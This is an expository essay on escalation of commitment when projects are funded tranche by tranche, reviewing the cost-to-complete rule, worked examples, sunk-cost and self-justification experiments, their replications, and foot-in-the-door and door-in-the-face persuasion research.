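# Escalation of commitment when funding is approved piece by piece

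## What escalation of commitment is and how small approvals add up

Escalation of commitment, commonly called throwing good money after bad, is the tendency to invest more in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, because of what has already been invested. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, in settings from the trivial to the grave. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, mentions both a caller who stays on hold and the American government repeatedly committing resources to the war in Vietnam.

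Many large projects receive their money in portions, each approved separately, so nobody decides on the whole sum. In principle, this should protect the funder, since every new request is a chance to stop. But it could also make the funder less likely to stop, if each request looks small compared with the value of a finished project.

Another of Radzicki and colleagues' examples, an ageing car, illustrates the terms. Suppose the owner has paid a garage $900 for two repairs, the car still does not run, and the garage now asks for $700 to replace the gearbox. The garage is the requester, which asks for resources, and the owner is the approver, who grants or refuses them. Each payment is a tranche, a portion of the funding with its own approval. The $900 is a sunk cost because the owner cannot get it back. The cost to complete is what the owner must still pay before the car runs, excluding the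 $900 already spent. It is $700 if the gearbox is the last fault. If the engine also has a crack that the garage has not found, the cost to complete is higher than either of them knows.

Now suppose that a similar car in working order sells for $600. An owner who still pays the $700 to avoid wasting the $900 is escalating. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, call this the sunk-cost effect and attribute it to a wish not to appear wasteful. They define it as a greater tendency to continue once an investment has been made. That definition is a little loose, because a project with money in it is usually also nearer its end, which is a good reason to continue. It is more useful to define the effect narrowly, as a greater willingness to continue that comes from the sunk cost itself and not from any difference in future costs and benefits.

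### The rule on cost to complete

Economists have a simple rule for the owner's problem. Let V be the value of the finished project and R the cost to complete it. The owner should approve the next tranche if V exceeds R and otherwise stop, regardless of past spending. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025), a study of how sunk costs affect company takeovers, quotes a leading finance textbook's advice to "Forget Sunk Costs". Official appraisals of half-built projects, such as the British railway High Speed 2, also leave out past spending.

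The reason is a line of algebra. Write S for the sunk cost. An approver who stops is down by S. One who finishes ends up with V − S − R. The difference between the two endings is V − R, and S has cancelled. (If stopping itself costs something, say K in cancellation fees, then finishing is right whenever V exceeds R − K.)

The rule can favor finishing a project that loses money overall. ArtsJournal's *The sunk cost fallacy* (2014) applies it to a new museum wing expected to cost $100 million and bring $130 million in benefits, none of which arrive until the wing is complete. Once the museum has spent $40 million, it should continue as long as the remaining cost is below $130 million. So it should finish even if the total cost has risen to nearly $170 million, almost $40 million more than the benefits.

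Past spending can still be evidence about V and R. McAfee and colleagues, quoted in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, consider a project whose total cost is unknown. Failure to finish it with a given amount is evidence about how much more it will need. In other projects, heavy spending means that success is close. Baliga and Ely (2009), in *Mnemonomics*, add the case of an investor who has forgotten some of the reasons for starting, so a high initial cost is a clue that the reasons were good. The rule still holds, but an approver who mentions past spending is not necessarily committing a fallacy. R is also an estimate, which the approver very often has to get from the requester.

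### Five approvals of 40

Suppose a project will be worth 100 when finished, and the requester asks for 40 at a time. At the five funding decisions, the estimated remaining cost is 80, 70, 60, 50 and then 40. The fifth payment completes the project.

| Decision | Spent so far | Estimated cost to complete | Apparent gain from continuing | True cost to complete | True gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
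| 1 | 0 | 80 | +20 | 200 | −100 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | +30 | 160 | −60 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | +40 | 120 | −20 |
| 4 | 120 | 50 | +50 | 80 | +20 |
| 5 | 160 | 40 | +60 | 40 | +60 |

Every approval passes the rule, because the estimate is below 100 each time. The total cost is nevertheless 200, and the loss is 100.

The true cost to complete is 200 minus what the approver has already spent, so it stays above V until spending reaches 100. Until then, stopping was the better choice. At the third decision, for instance, the approver would have lost 80 by stopping and 100 by finishing. By the fourth decision, stopping would have lost 120, while finishing would still have lost 100. Only the first three of the five approvals were therefore mistakes, but the approver could not have worked out from the estimates when finishing became the better choice.

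The most awkward part of the example seems to be the fourth column, where the apparent gain from continuing rises from 20 to 60 while the project gets steadily worse. This happens because each estimate of the remaining cost is a little lower than the last, and the approver looks only at these estimates. Adding past spending to each estimate gives a forecast of the total cost, which runs 80, 110, 140, 170, 200 and exceeds V by the second decision. The rule correctly leaves this forecast out of the choice between stopping and finishing, but the forecast is the clearest available sign that the estimates are wrong.

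An approver who took the sign seriously might reason that 40 of spending had reduced the estimate by only 10, so at this rate the remaining 70 would cost 280. The approver would then correctly refuse at the second decision. At the fifth decision, the same reasoning turns an estimate of 40 into 160, and the approver would mistakenly refuse when one more tranche would have finished the job.

### Why approvers continue

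An outsider who saw five approvals and a loss of 100 would probably call this project escalation. Whether it is depends on the definition. Radzicki and colleagues describe escalation by its result, as investing beyond the point where benefits equal costs. On the narrower definition, where past spending has to be the reason for continuing, the example contains no escalation, because the approver made each decision the way textbooks recommend.

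So the same record of approvals can have three causes. The approver may be influenced by the sunk-cost effect, may trust estimates that keep proving too low, or may be right to finish a project that nobody should have started. These causes can occur together or at different times, and they call for different remedies. For example, telling approvers to ignore past spending does not correct estimates that are too low.

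A manager can trust a low estimate for a long time without being stupid. Radzicki and colleagues simulated a manager who expects a project to cost $500,000 and bring in $750,000. Over 48 months the news is always bad, with costs running ahead of benefits. The manager's forecast is a weighted average of the original estimate and the trend so far, with the weight shifting gradually to the trend. The original estimate still counts for 0.74 of the forecast when 70 per cent of the schedule remains, and for about a third at the halfway point. Expected cost doesn't overtake expected benefit until month 17. Even then the manager carries on, because in the model stopping would lose more than finishing. Past spending is included in both losses and cancels out, much as it does in the algebra above. The simulation shows that slow learning followed by sensible completion can look exactly like escalation.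 It cannot show how often that happens, because Radzicki and colleagues set the costs above the benefits to produce the pattern.

The economic argument that finishing a poor project can be the correct decision comes from Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. In their model, a good project needs one unit of capital and a poor one needs two, and the bank cannot tell them apart at the start. Suppose a poor project returns 1.5 once finished. It is not worth starting, because it costs 2. But by the time the bank discovers that the project is poor, it has already lent the first unit, and lending a second will bring back 1.5. Lending again is correct at that step because it reduces the bank's total loss from 1 to 0.5.

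Entrepreneurs can foresee that the bank will refinance a poor project once it has begun. They gain pay or reputation from a finished project and lose out if the bank stops them halfway, so a believable threat to stop would keep poor projects away. Because the threat is not believable, entrepreneurs propose poor projects anyway. Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to have a different lender supply the second unit of funding. The first lender must then share the return, so it has less reason to look after the project. That makes the project worth less on completion, and refinancing it may no longer be profitable. This disciplines bad borrowers but also discourages good projects that are slow to mature.

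Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who predicted that by the time opponents challenged a plant's licence, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop it. They treat this reasoning as irrational, however compelling it may seem, but the quotation alone is not enough to establish that. If the steel and concrete have brought the cost to complete below the value of a working plant, finishing is right, and the executive's plan works on a rational approver. If they have not, the plan works only on an approver swayed by the sunk cost. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, writes of "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs", a phrase that fits the first case.

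### Telling the causes apart

Detecting the sunk-cost effect requires cases in which past spending differs but V and R do not. Real projects rarely provide such cases, because the ones with the most money already spent tend to be closest to completion, and the people who agreed to pay the most tended to expect the most. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) reports studies, whose participants included bank managers and students, in which closeness to completion strongly influenced the intention to invest and sunk cost did not have its typical effect. Laboratory evidence is divided in other ways too. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) reports the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when participants had money at stake.

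Outside the laboratory, chance changes in price can help separate the effect of past spending from other reasons for continuing. In some mergers the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so the dollar price moves with the stock market between the signing of the deal and its completion. Guenzel used only the part of that movement that came from the market as a whole, which is unlikely to reflect anything about the business being bought. Buyers that happened to pay more were slower to sell the business later. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost changes reduced the rate of sale by 8 to 9 per cent. Market movements after completion, which could not alter the price, had no such relation to later sales. Low estimates and correct decisions to finish a project seem unlikely to produce that pattern.

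A dated series of forecasts can show whether low estimates led to the approvals. If each forecast of the cost to complete was lower than what the work then cost, and the approver had no better figure, the sunk-cost effect isn't needed to explain the approvals. The case against the approver is stronger if they had a better figure. If they accepted a credible estimate of the cost to complete that was above V and still paid, a forecasting error doesn't explain the decision.

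Judging whether it was correct to finish a project requires reconstructing V and R at each decision, and V is often the harder of the two. Expo 86 was a world's fair in Vancouver whose projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, with an estimated operating loss of over $300 million. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw, two of the main escalation researchers, presented it as a prototype of escalation, driven in part by William Bennett, the provincial premier, who had staked his career on it. Radzicki and colleagues interviewed Bennett, who said the fair was also meant to bring tourism, Pacific trade, international attention and lasting infrastructure, none of which ticket sales would measure. If those benefits were real, V was far larger than the fair's revenue and finishing may have been correct. But a politician's account of a controversial decision is weak evidence of this, and a written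 valuation from before the overruns would be much stronger.

### What staging is worth

None of this is an argument for approving everything at once. The case for dividing a project into stages is that the approver can buy information cheaply and then act on it. Suppose again that V is 100. A first tranche of 10 reveals whether the rest will cost 60 or 160, with equal odds. In the good case the approver finishes and gains 100 − 10 − 60, or 30. In the bad case the rule requires stopping, since 160 exceeds 100, and the approver loses the 10. The average is

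½ × 30 + ½ × (−10) = +10.

An approver who never stops will finish the bad project as well and lose 70 on it. The average is then

½ × 30 + ½ × (−70) = −20,

which is what the approver would have got by committing to the whole project on the first day. The entire benefit of staging, 30 on average, lies in the willingness to stop. If the approver stops in some fraction q of the bad cases, staging is worth −20 + 30q, so the approver has to stop in two bad cases out of three merely to break even.

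The approver also needs accurate information in time to act on it. If the requester reports the bad case as 90 instead of 160, an approver who follows the rule will go ahead. Timing matters because the option to stop loses value as money is spent. If the approver learns the true cost only after 80 of the project's total 170 has been spent, the remaining 90 is less than V and finishing has become the right choice.

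Finance scholars call an arrangement like this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest further once more is known. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that making investments in sequence is not enough to create an option. They worry about projects whose aims keep changing. The more possibilities a firm's own exploration uncovers, the less clear the decision to abandon a project becomes, because a project that has failed at its first aim can usually be given another.

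Some evidence suggests that the worry is justified even among professionals. Venture capital firms invest in rounds so that they can drop companies that disappoint. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, studied American venture investments from 1989 to 2004 and found that firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were declining. Guler attributes this less to individual psychology than to politics inside the firm and pressure from co-investors and the people whose money the firm manages.

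Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, found a similar pattern at the handset maker Sony Ericsson, where projects had to pass a series of reviews, or gates, meant to keep early commitments small. Early on, a project's business case was too uncertain to refute. By the time people could have refuted it, they were concentrating on completing the project and did not update the case. More surprisingly, *Stage-Gate Escalation* reports that when someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention this drew from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely.

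Gates can also fail in the other direction, by stopping projects that would have succeeded. *Get fat fast* examines whether they lead companies to do this, particularly where people usually underestimate the workload at the start. A high rate of stopping is therefore no proof of good judgement. But an approver who never stops a project gains nothing from staging, and the arithmetic cannot show whether approvers do stop when the news is bad and the next request is small.

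## Experiments on investing again after a loss

In November 1981 the US Senate debated the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a partly built canal through Mississippi and Alabama that would give Tennessee River barges a shorter route to the Gulf of Mexico. Arkes and Blumer quote two of its defenders. Senator Denton of Alabama called it "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars" to stop a project that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Sasser of Tennessee said that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested".

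Neither speech proves that past spending changed anyone's vote. Sasser's point about lateness is partly that finishing would cost little, and both senators represented states that the canal would serve. Arkes and Blumer concede in a footnote that the senators may have had other motives. They claim only that the senators apparently expected the sunk cost to persuade people better than other arguments would. To test whether sunk costs do persuade people, an experimenter has to give two groups the same prospects but different amounts of past spending.

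### Staw's two divisions

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports the experiment that started the field. In it, 240 business students at the University of Illinois each played a financial vice-president of an imaginary company that was losing money. They received ten years of sales and earnings figures for two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. Each student had to give all $10 million of research money to one division and write a short explanation of the choice.

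The scenario then moved forward five years. Half of the students, chosen at random, learned that the division that had received the first $10 million had returned to profit while the other was losing more money. The rest learned the reverse. The students could then divide another $20 million for research between the two divisions in any proportion, and Staw measured how much went to the division funded the first time.

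Only half of the participants made the first decision themselves. The others read that a predecessor had made it, saw the good or bad results, and divided the $20 million. The average second allocations to the original division were roughly as follows.

| | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first decision | $9.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Predecessor made the first decision | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

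Students who had picked a division and watched it fail gave it about 65 per cent of the new money, while the other three groups gave a little under half. Bad results raised the allocation by $3.8 million among students who had chosen the division themselves, and by about $1 million among those who had been told of someone else's choice. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which students backed the division again in the hope of showing that they had been right the first time.

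The sunk cost was $10 million in all four of Staw's groups. The groups differed in who had spent the money and how it had turned out. Staw's result was therefore not a sunk-cost effect in the narrow sense, which requires past spending to differ between groups.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, object that the task has no right answer. The case gives no information about what the next dollar would earn in either division, so a student could defend almost any split. This is true, which means $13.0 million was not necessarily a mistake. But the objection does less to weaken the comparison between choosers and inheritors, because both groups saw the same kind of figures.

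Choosers may also have differed from inheritors in how they judged the division's prospects. A student who picks Consumer Products presumably likes its prospects, whereas one who takes over from a predecessor may never have agreed with the choice. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists preference for the original option as a cause of escalation separate from responsibility for it. Preference would lead choosers to give more than inheritors after both good and bad results, and they did give slightly more after good ones. But it doesn't easily explain why choosers gave more to a failing division than to a successful one.

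### Planes, plays and ski trips

Arkes and Blumer varied the sunk cost. In their best-known scenario, the participant is president of an airline that has spent $10 million developing a "radar-blank" plane, one that conventional radar can't detect. When the project is 90 per cent complete, a competitor starts selling a plane that also escapes radar and is much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the money. A second group read the same news about the competitor, but this time the project hadn't begun, and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of the company's research funds to start developing such a plane. Of the 60 people in this group, 10 agreed.

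The gap between 85 per cent and 17 is very large for a psychology experiment, but the two groups were not considering the same purchase. For the first group, $1 million would complete a $10 million plane. For the second, $1 million would have to pay for a whole plane, presumably a worse one. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and repeated the second version with $10 million in place of $1 million. The answers were the same, with 10 in favour and 50 against. The planes were now equivalent, but the first group needed only another $1 million to complete theirs, while the second needed $10 million. Neither comparison keeps both the value of the finished plane and the cost to complete it constant. In the studies in *Too Close to Quit*, closeness to completion mattered and sunk cost did not have its usual effect, so completion probably explains a good deal of the gap.

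Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The 76 students whose company had already paid for most of it gave an average of 41, and the 82 whose company had paid nothing gave 34. That difference seems too small to explain why 85 per cent chose to invest in the first case and only 17 per cent in the second. But it does reveal a weakness in the rule on cost to complete, which takes the value of the finished project as given. If past spending makes approvers more optimistic about that value, they can follow the rule and still escalate. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led students to continue or whether students became optimistic because they had decided to continue.

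Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment is much cleaner, since customers paid real money and their prices were assigned at random. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 paid either the normal $15, $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had come as couples and counted the other 54 people's colour-coded ticket stubs after every performance. Over the first five plays, full-price customers used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer significant. The effect of paying more seems to have lasted about six months.

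Later writers have relied heavily on this study, but it was small, with fewer than 20 people in each group. Arkes and Blumer also used one-sided tests. With the more usual two-sided test, neither difference in the first half of the season would have been significant. The two discounts also had the same effect, which is odd. If the sunk cost was responsible, people who had paid $8 should have skipped more plays than people who had paid $13. Perhaps a discount of any size made the season look less attractive.

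Another of the scenarios seems to be weak evidence for the sunk-cost effect, because students answered similarly when there was no sunk cost. In the first version, the participant holds tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and can't sell or return either. The Michigan trip cost $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50, but the participant expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to its larger sunk cost. In a later version, the participant wins a free trip from a radio station and has to pick one of the two destinations. Nobody has paid anything, but 44 of 86 students still chose Michigan. The difference from the first version was not significant, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about whether having one's own money at stake matters. Perhaps many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, whatever the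 scenario said about enjoyment, in which case the first version doesn't measure the sunk-cost effect either.

They also used this scenario as evidence that training in economics does not protect against the sunk cost effect. About a third of students chose the Michigan trip whether or not they had studied economics. The economics students had covered sunk costs in their lectures and textbook that term, and their teacher handed out the questionnaire. But if students chose the Michigan trip because they took its higher price as a sign of quality, a lecture on sunk costs would not have changed their choices.

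### What each explanation implies for a new approver

Psychologists have explained these results mainly by self-justification, prospect theory and reluctance to appear wasteful. These explanations have different implications for an approver who takes over somebody else's project. The difference matters for piecemeal approval because a long project can easily outlast the person who approved its first tranche.

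If self-justification is the cause, a new approver should be much less prone to escalate, because stopping the project would only show that somebody else had been wrong. This is why the standard advice is to hand later decisions to a different person. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) reports a possible exception. Students did a version of Staw's task in which a stranger had made the first, failed choice. Those who had tried to imagine the stranger's thoughts and feelings put more into the failing division than those told to stay objective. In another experiment, economics students who had first written about a time when they worked with other people put in more than those who had written about working alone, and they felt worse about themselves on seeing the stranger's results. The differences were moderate to large, at 0.58 and 0.96 standard deviations, but with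 only 55 and 33 participants the true sizes could be a good deal smaller.

Prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, proposes that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. On this account, which doesn't involve guilt or embarrassment, a person who is already $10 million down hardly feels the loss of another million but finds a chance of getting back to zero very attractive.

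The economist Richard Thaler expressed this as an inequality about a football game. A fan has paid p dollars for a ticket, and on the day of the game there is a blizzard. Let g be the enjoyment of the game and c the misery of sitting in the snow, both measured in dollars, and let v be the function that converts gains and losses into felt value. The fan goes if

v(g) + v(−(c + p)) > v(−p).

The left side is the value of going, which is the pleasure of the game, v(g), plus the pain of the snow and the ticket price felt as a single loss, v(−(c + p)). The right side is the value of staying at home, where the fan feels only the loss of the ticket price. Thaler assumes that the pleasure of the game exactly balances the misery of the snow, so v(g) = −v(−c). Someone with a free ticket would then be indifferent between going and staying at home.

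To see why the fan who paid will go, suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain, the ticket costs $16, and the snow is as bad as losing $9. The snow on its own would cause 3 units of pain, so v(g) is 3. Going is worth 3 − √(16 + 9), or −2, and staying at home is worth −√16, or −4. The fan goes because the snow adds only 1 unit of pain to the 4 from the lost ticket money, instead of the 3 it would cause on its own.

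Arkes and Blumer cite a second feature of prospect theory, that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Stopping a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope of avoiding it, even if a larger loss is more likely.

All of this depends on the fan still counting the $16 as a loss. A fan who has written it off starts from zero, like the person with the free ticket. A new approver might also start from zero, in which case past spending should have no influence. But a new approver might instead see the project as $10 million down, as the old approver did, and feel the same pull to recover the money. Prospect theory doesn't determine which reference point the new approver will use.

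Arkes and Blumer preferred the explanation that people are reluctant to appear wasteful. They asked 89 students to imagine having heated two identical TV dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other for $5, with only enough appetite for one. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner, even though neither choice would save any money.

Fear of waste can also make people refuse to spend. In another scenario, a printing company has just bought a new press for $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers it a better one for $10,000. Only 43 of 81 students would buy the second press, compared with 49 of 64 when the company had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks instead. Some of the first group remarked that the company already had a good, expensive new press. An approver with the same attitude might keep paying to finish an old system and turn down a cheap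 replacement for it. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, gives some support to fear of waste as the explanation. Two of its three scenarios reproduced the original result, and in one of those, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

A new approver should also feel this reluctance, because the money is wasted whoever spent it. But Arkes and Blumer expected it to be weaker when the money or the first decision was someone else's. They tested this by describing the radar-blank plane in the third person, as the project of an "Acme Airline Company". In this version, 37 of 58 students (64 per cent) would finish the plane, compared with 85 per cent when the student was the president. They took this as a sign that personal involvement strengthens the sunk-cost effect, but called the support equivocal because the ski-trip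 experiment had shown no such difference.

However, students were also less willing to start the project when the question was in the third person. Only 2 of 37 would start it, compared with 10 of 60 when they answered as president. The share willing to finish the project exceeded the share willing to start it by 69 percentage points among those answering as president and by 58 among those answering as outsiders. Most of the gap therefore remained when students had no decision of their own to defend, so self-justification can account for only a small part of it. The rest could come from fear of waste, closeness to completion or both.

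### Repeating Staw's experiment

Armstrong and colleagues initially believed Staw's result and wanted to see whether it extended to marketing. Staw sent them the original case materials. They replaced the research money in the case with advertising money, and in their last experiment with product design money, and had every participant make the first decision. They made seven comparisons between good and bad results, with 365 business students in all. On average, students gave their original choice 54 per cent of the second sum after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones, compared with 64.8 and 46.0 per cent in Staw's experiment. In five of the seven comparisons, students gave more after good results, the opposite of what Staw found. Armstrong and colleagues also mention an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 participants whose choice had failed gave it only 46 per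 cent.

The change of subject could be the reason. Research takes years to produce returns, so a vice-president might reasonably ignore five bad years, whereas advertising should work quickly or not at all. Armstrong and colleagues checked this by relabelling the annual results as quarterly ones for some of the students, so that only 15 months had passed. In both advertising experiments that used quarterly results, those students leaned towards escalation, by 64 per cent to 54 and by 58 to 54, but neither difference was significant. With product design, they leaned the other way.

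Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the journal *Economics and Business Review*, kept Staw's research story and translated it into Polish. Their final sample also happened to be 365 people. They restored the group that inherits a predecessor's choice, so they tested the full design. They found no detectable difference between participants who had made the first decision themselves and those who had inherited it. The combination that had mattered in 1976, a bad result following one's own choice, had no unusual effect either. Participants gave somewhat more to divisions that had done well. Białek and colleagues call this result consistent with Staw's, but Staw's participants who had made the first choice themselves gave more to divisions that had done badly.

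The sample gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. The chance is lower for a combined effect of two factors, which is what Staw had reported. The participants don't seem to have answered carelessly. Only 40 took the lazy option of splitting the money equally, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

Staw's choosers had to justify their first decision in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it might improve people's memory of the case. A defender of Staw could object to this change, since writing down one's reasons may well be what creates the commitment. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the written explanation, had participants put a name or social security number on their papers, and still found no escalation.

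Other recent attempts have been more favorable to the original. FORRT's public register of replications lists a 2022 experiment with a mixed outcome in its entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for Staw's findings on personal responsibility. That result deserves some weight because the researchers preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they had the results. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave the task to a language model, which moved money away from failing divisions.

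Older research gives a more favourable impression. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many earlier studies and supported both sunk costs and personal responsibility as causes of escalation. With so much research behind them, these effects are probably not entirely illusory. But if journals preferred to print experiments in which people escalated, the pooled average will be too high. A preregistered replication or a large failed one seems a better guide to the size of the responsibility effect.

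Another weakness of the original experiments and most of the repetitions is that participants divide imaginary millions and gain or lose nothing by their choices. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that hardly any experiments on responsibility have had real consequences. This could bias the results in either direction. A student has no career to protect, which should weaken self-justification, but also loses nothing by stubbornly backing a failing division.

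### The trouble with cognitive dissonance

Self-justification gets much of its plausibility from the older theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they relieve it by changing the beliefs. On this view, an approver who believes they are competent and has just lost $10 million can remove the conflict by deciding that the project was sound after all.

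In 2024, a group of 39 laboratories in 19 countries, led by the psychologist David Vaidis, reported that it had repeated one of the central dissonance experiments with 4,898 participants. Participants wrote an essay that argued against their own opinion. Some were reminded that they could refuse, and the others had little choice. According to the theory, the people who wrote freely should shift their opinion further towards the essay, because they can't tell themselves that someone made them do it. The laboratories found no significant difference between the two groups. People who argued against their own opinion did shift it more than people who wrote on a neutral subject, but apparently not because they had been free to refuse.

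Free choice plays the same role in the essay experiment as personal responsibility does in Staw's, since people should defend what they chose more strongly than what someone else chose for them. The 2024 result therefore weakens the reason for expecting Staw's pattern and makes the failed replications less surprising. Arkes and Blumer had already doubted that dissonance explained much. They pointed out that people in dissonance experiments come to like an unpleasant task, whereas investors do not usually begin to enjoy a failing investment.

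Self-justification could explain escalation without dissonance, at least in organisations. A manager who expects to be dismissed when a project closes has an obvious reason to keep it open, even without believing in it. An anonymous questionnaire is poorly suited to detecting this kind of justification, which is directed at other people. The laboratory evidence against Staw's account is mainly evidence against private justification, in which approvers deceive themselves.

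### How much is left

The evidence for the sunk-cost effect itself is fairly good, though the effect is much smaller than the radar-blank plane experiment suggests. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for a better one. Refusing made no economic sense, yet 23 per cent refused. They attribute roughly a third of these refusals to the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, which leaves about 15 per cent of people who held on because of the work they had put in. The theatre customers who had paid full price went to about 0.8 more plays out of five, and only for half a season. Guenzel's estimate for company takeovers is also modest, and Negrini and colleagues found the reverse effect when people had real money at stake.

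The willingness to finish a nearly complete project looks much larger, and outsiders show it as well as the people who began the project. It becomes a problem when the project only seems nearly complete.

The extra commitment of people who made the first decision is the least secure of these findings, although it started the field. Staw estimated it at $3.8 million out of $20 million, but two later research teams with 365 participants each did not find it, and the preregistered study found it only in part. The true effect is probably well below Staw's estimate and may be close to zero when nobody is watching. This weakens the case for handing a project to a new approver, at least when the only aim is to avoid self-justification.

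It is harder to say how these findings apply to piecemeal approval. Staw's students made only one further decision, about a sum twice as large as the first, and Arkes and Blumer's participants, in the role of company president, were deciding on the final payment. None of them faced a long series of small requests, where each approval adds a little to the sunk cost and each new sum looks minor beside what has already been spent.

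## Experiments on small requests followed by larger ones

A requester who needs a large sum might ask for it in steps, hoping the approver will grant piece by piece what they would refuse as a whole. The closest parallel in social psychology is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a larger one. The name comes from door-to-door salesmen, who used the technique long before anyone studied it.

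### The foot in the door

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, published the first experiments in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. In one of them, a caller who claimed to represent a consumer group telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards to list every product. Of the 36 women who had answered the soap questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of another 36 who received only the large request.

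Two more groups of 36 women helped to explain the effect. In one, the caller asked whether the women would answer the questions but never went on to ask them, and 33 per cent later agreed to the visit. In the other, the caller only described the consumer group, and 28 per cent agreed. Familiarity with the caller therefore seems to explain little of the effect. Doing the small favour may matter more than promising to do it, though the difference between 53 and 33 per cent is only seven women.

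In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked householders to put a very large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of them for one of four small favours.

| Small request two weeks earlier | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
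| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

The last row is the most surprising because a petition about scenery has almost nothing to do with a road safety sign. A different person made the second request, so householders were not simply being loyal to whoever had made the first. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have done a small favour begin to see themselves as the kind of people who do such things.

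In both experiments, however, Freedman and Fraser made the large request all at once. A householder who had displayed the small sign still had to accept the whole of the large one, and could see exactly how large it was. They measured whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. With piecemeal approval, nobody is asked to agree to the whole amount at once. This could make it more effective than the foot-in-the-door technique, but their experiments didn't test that.

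The effect also shrank as other researchers studied it. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon pooled the experiments available by the early 1980s. Even under the best conditions, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between making a small request first and getting agreement to the large one, roughly equivalent to raising agreement from 42 to 58 per cent. The correlation was about 0.32 in the soap experiment and about 0.6 for the two safe-driving signs. The technique also worked only for requests that served a good cause, so it may not work for corporate budgets.

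Małgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dariusz Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), making the small request first increased agreement to the larger one in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. They note that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the one in 1966.

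Whether a small first request helps depends on who makes the larger one and how soon. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, had either the same person or a new one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. The small request increased agreement in three of the four combinations. When the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than if they had received only the large request. Splitting a request may therefore hurt a requester who returns within the hour, but a project team that returns every few months is more like the same requester after a delay, so it has little reason to worry about this effect.

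### Asking for more first, or raising the price later

Making a large request first and then a smaller one works about as well. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who were asked only about the zoo. The usual explanation of this door-in-the-face technique is that the smaller request looks like a concession, so people feel they should concede something in return.

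The door-in-the-face finding has held up better than the foot-in-the-door finding. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained similar rates of agreement. They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne, according to their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. Still, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a small average effect, 0.14 for agreeing to a request and 0.08 for carrying it out.

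So a requester doesn't clearly gain by hiding the total. If they ask for the whole sum, are refused, and then ask for only a first tranche, they might do just as well, and the approver would at least have seen what the project costs.

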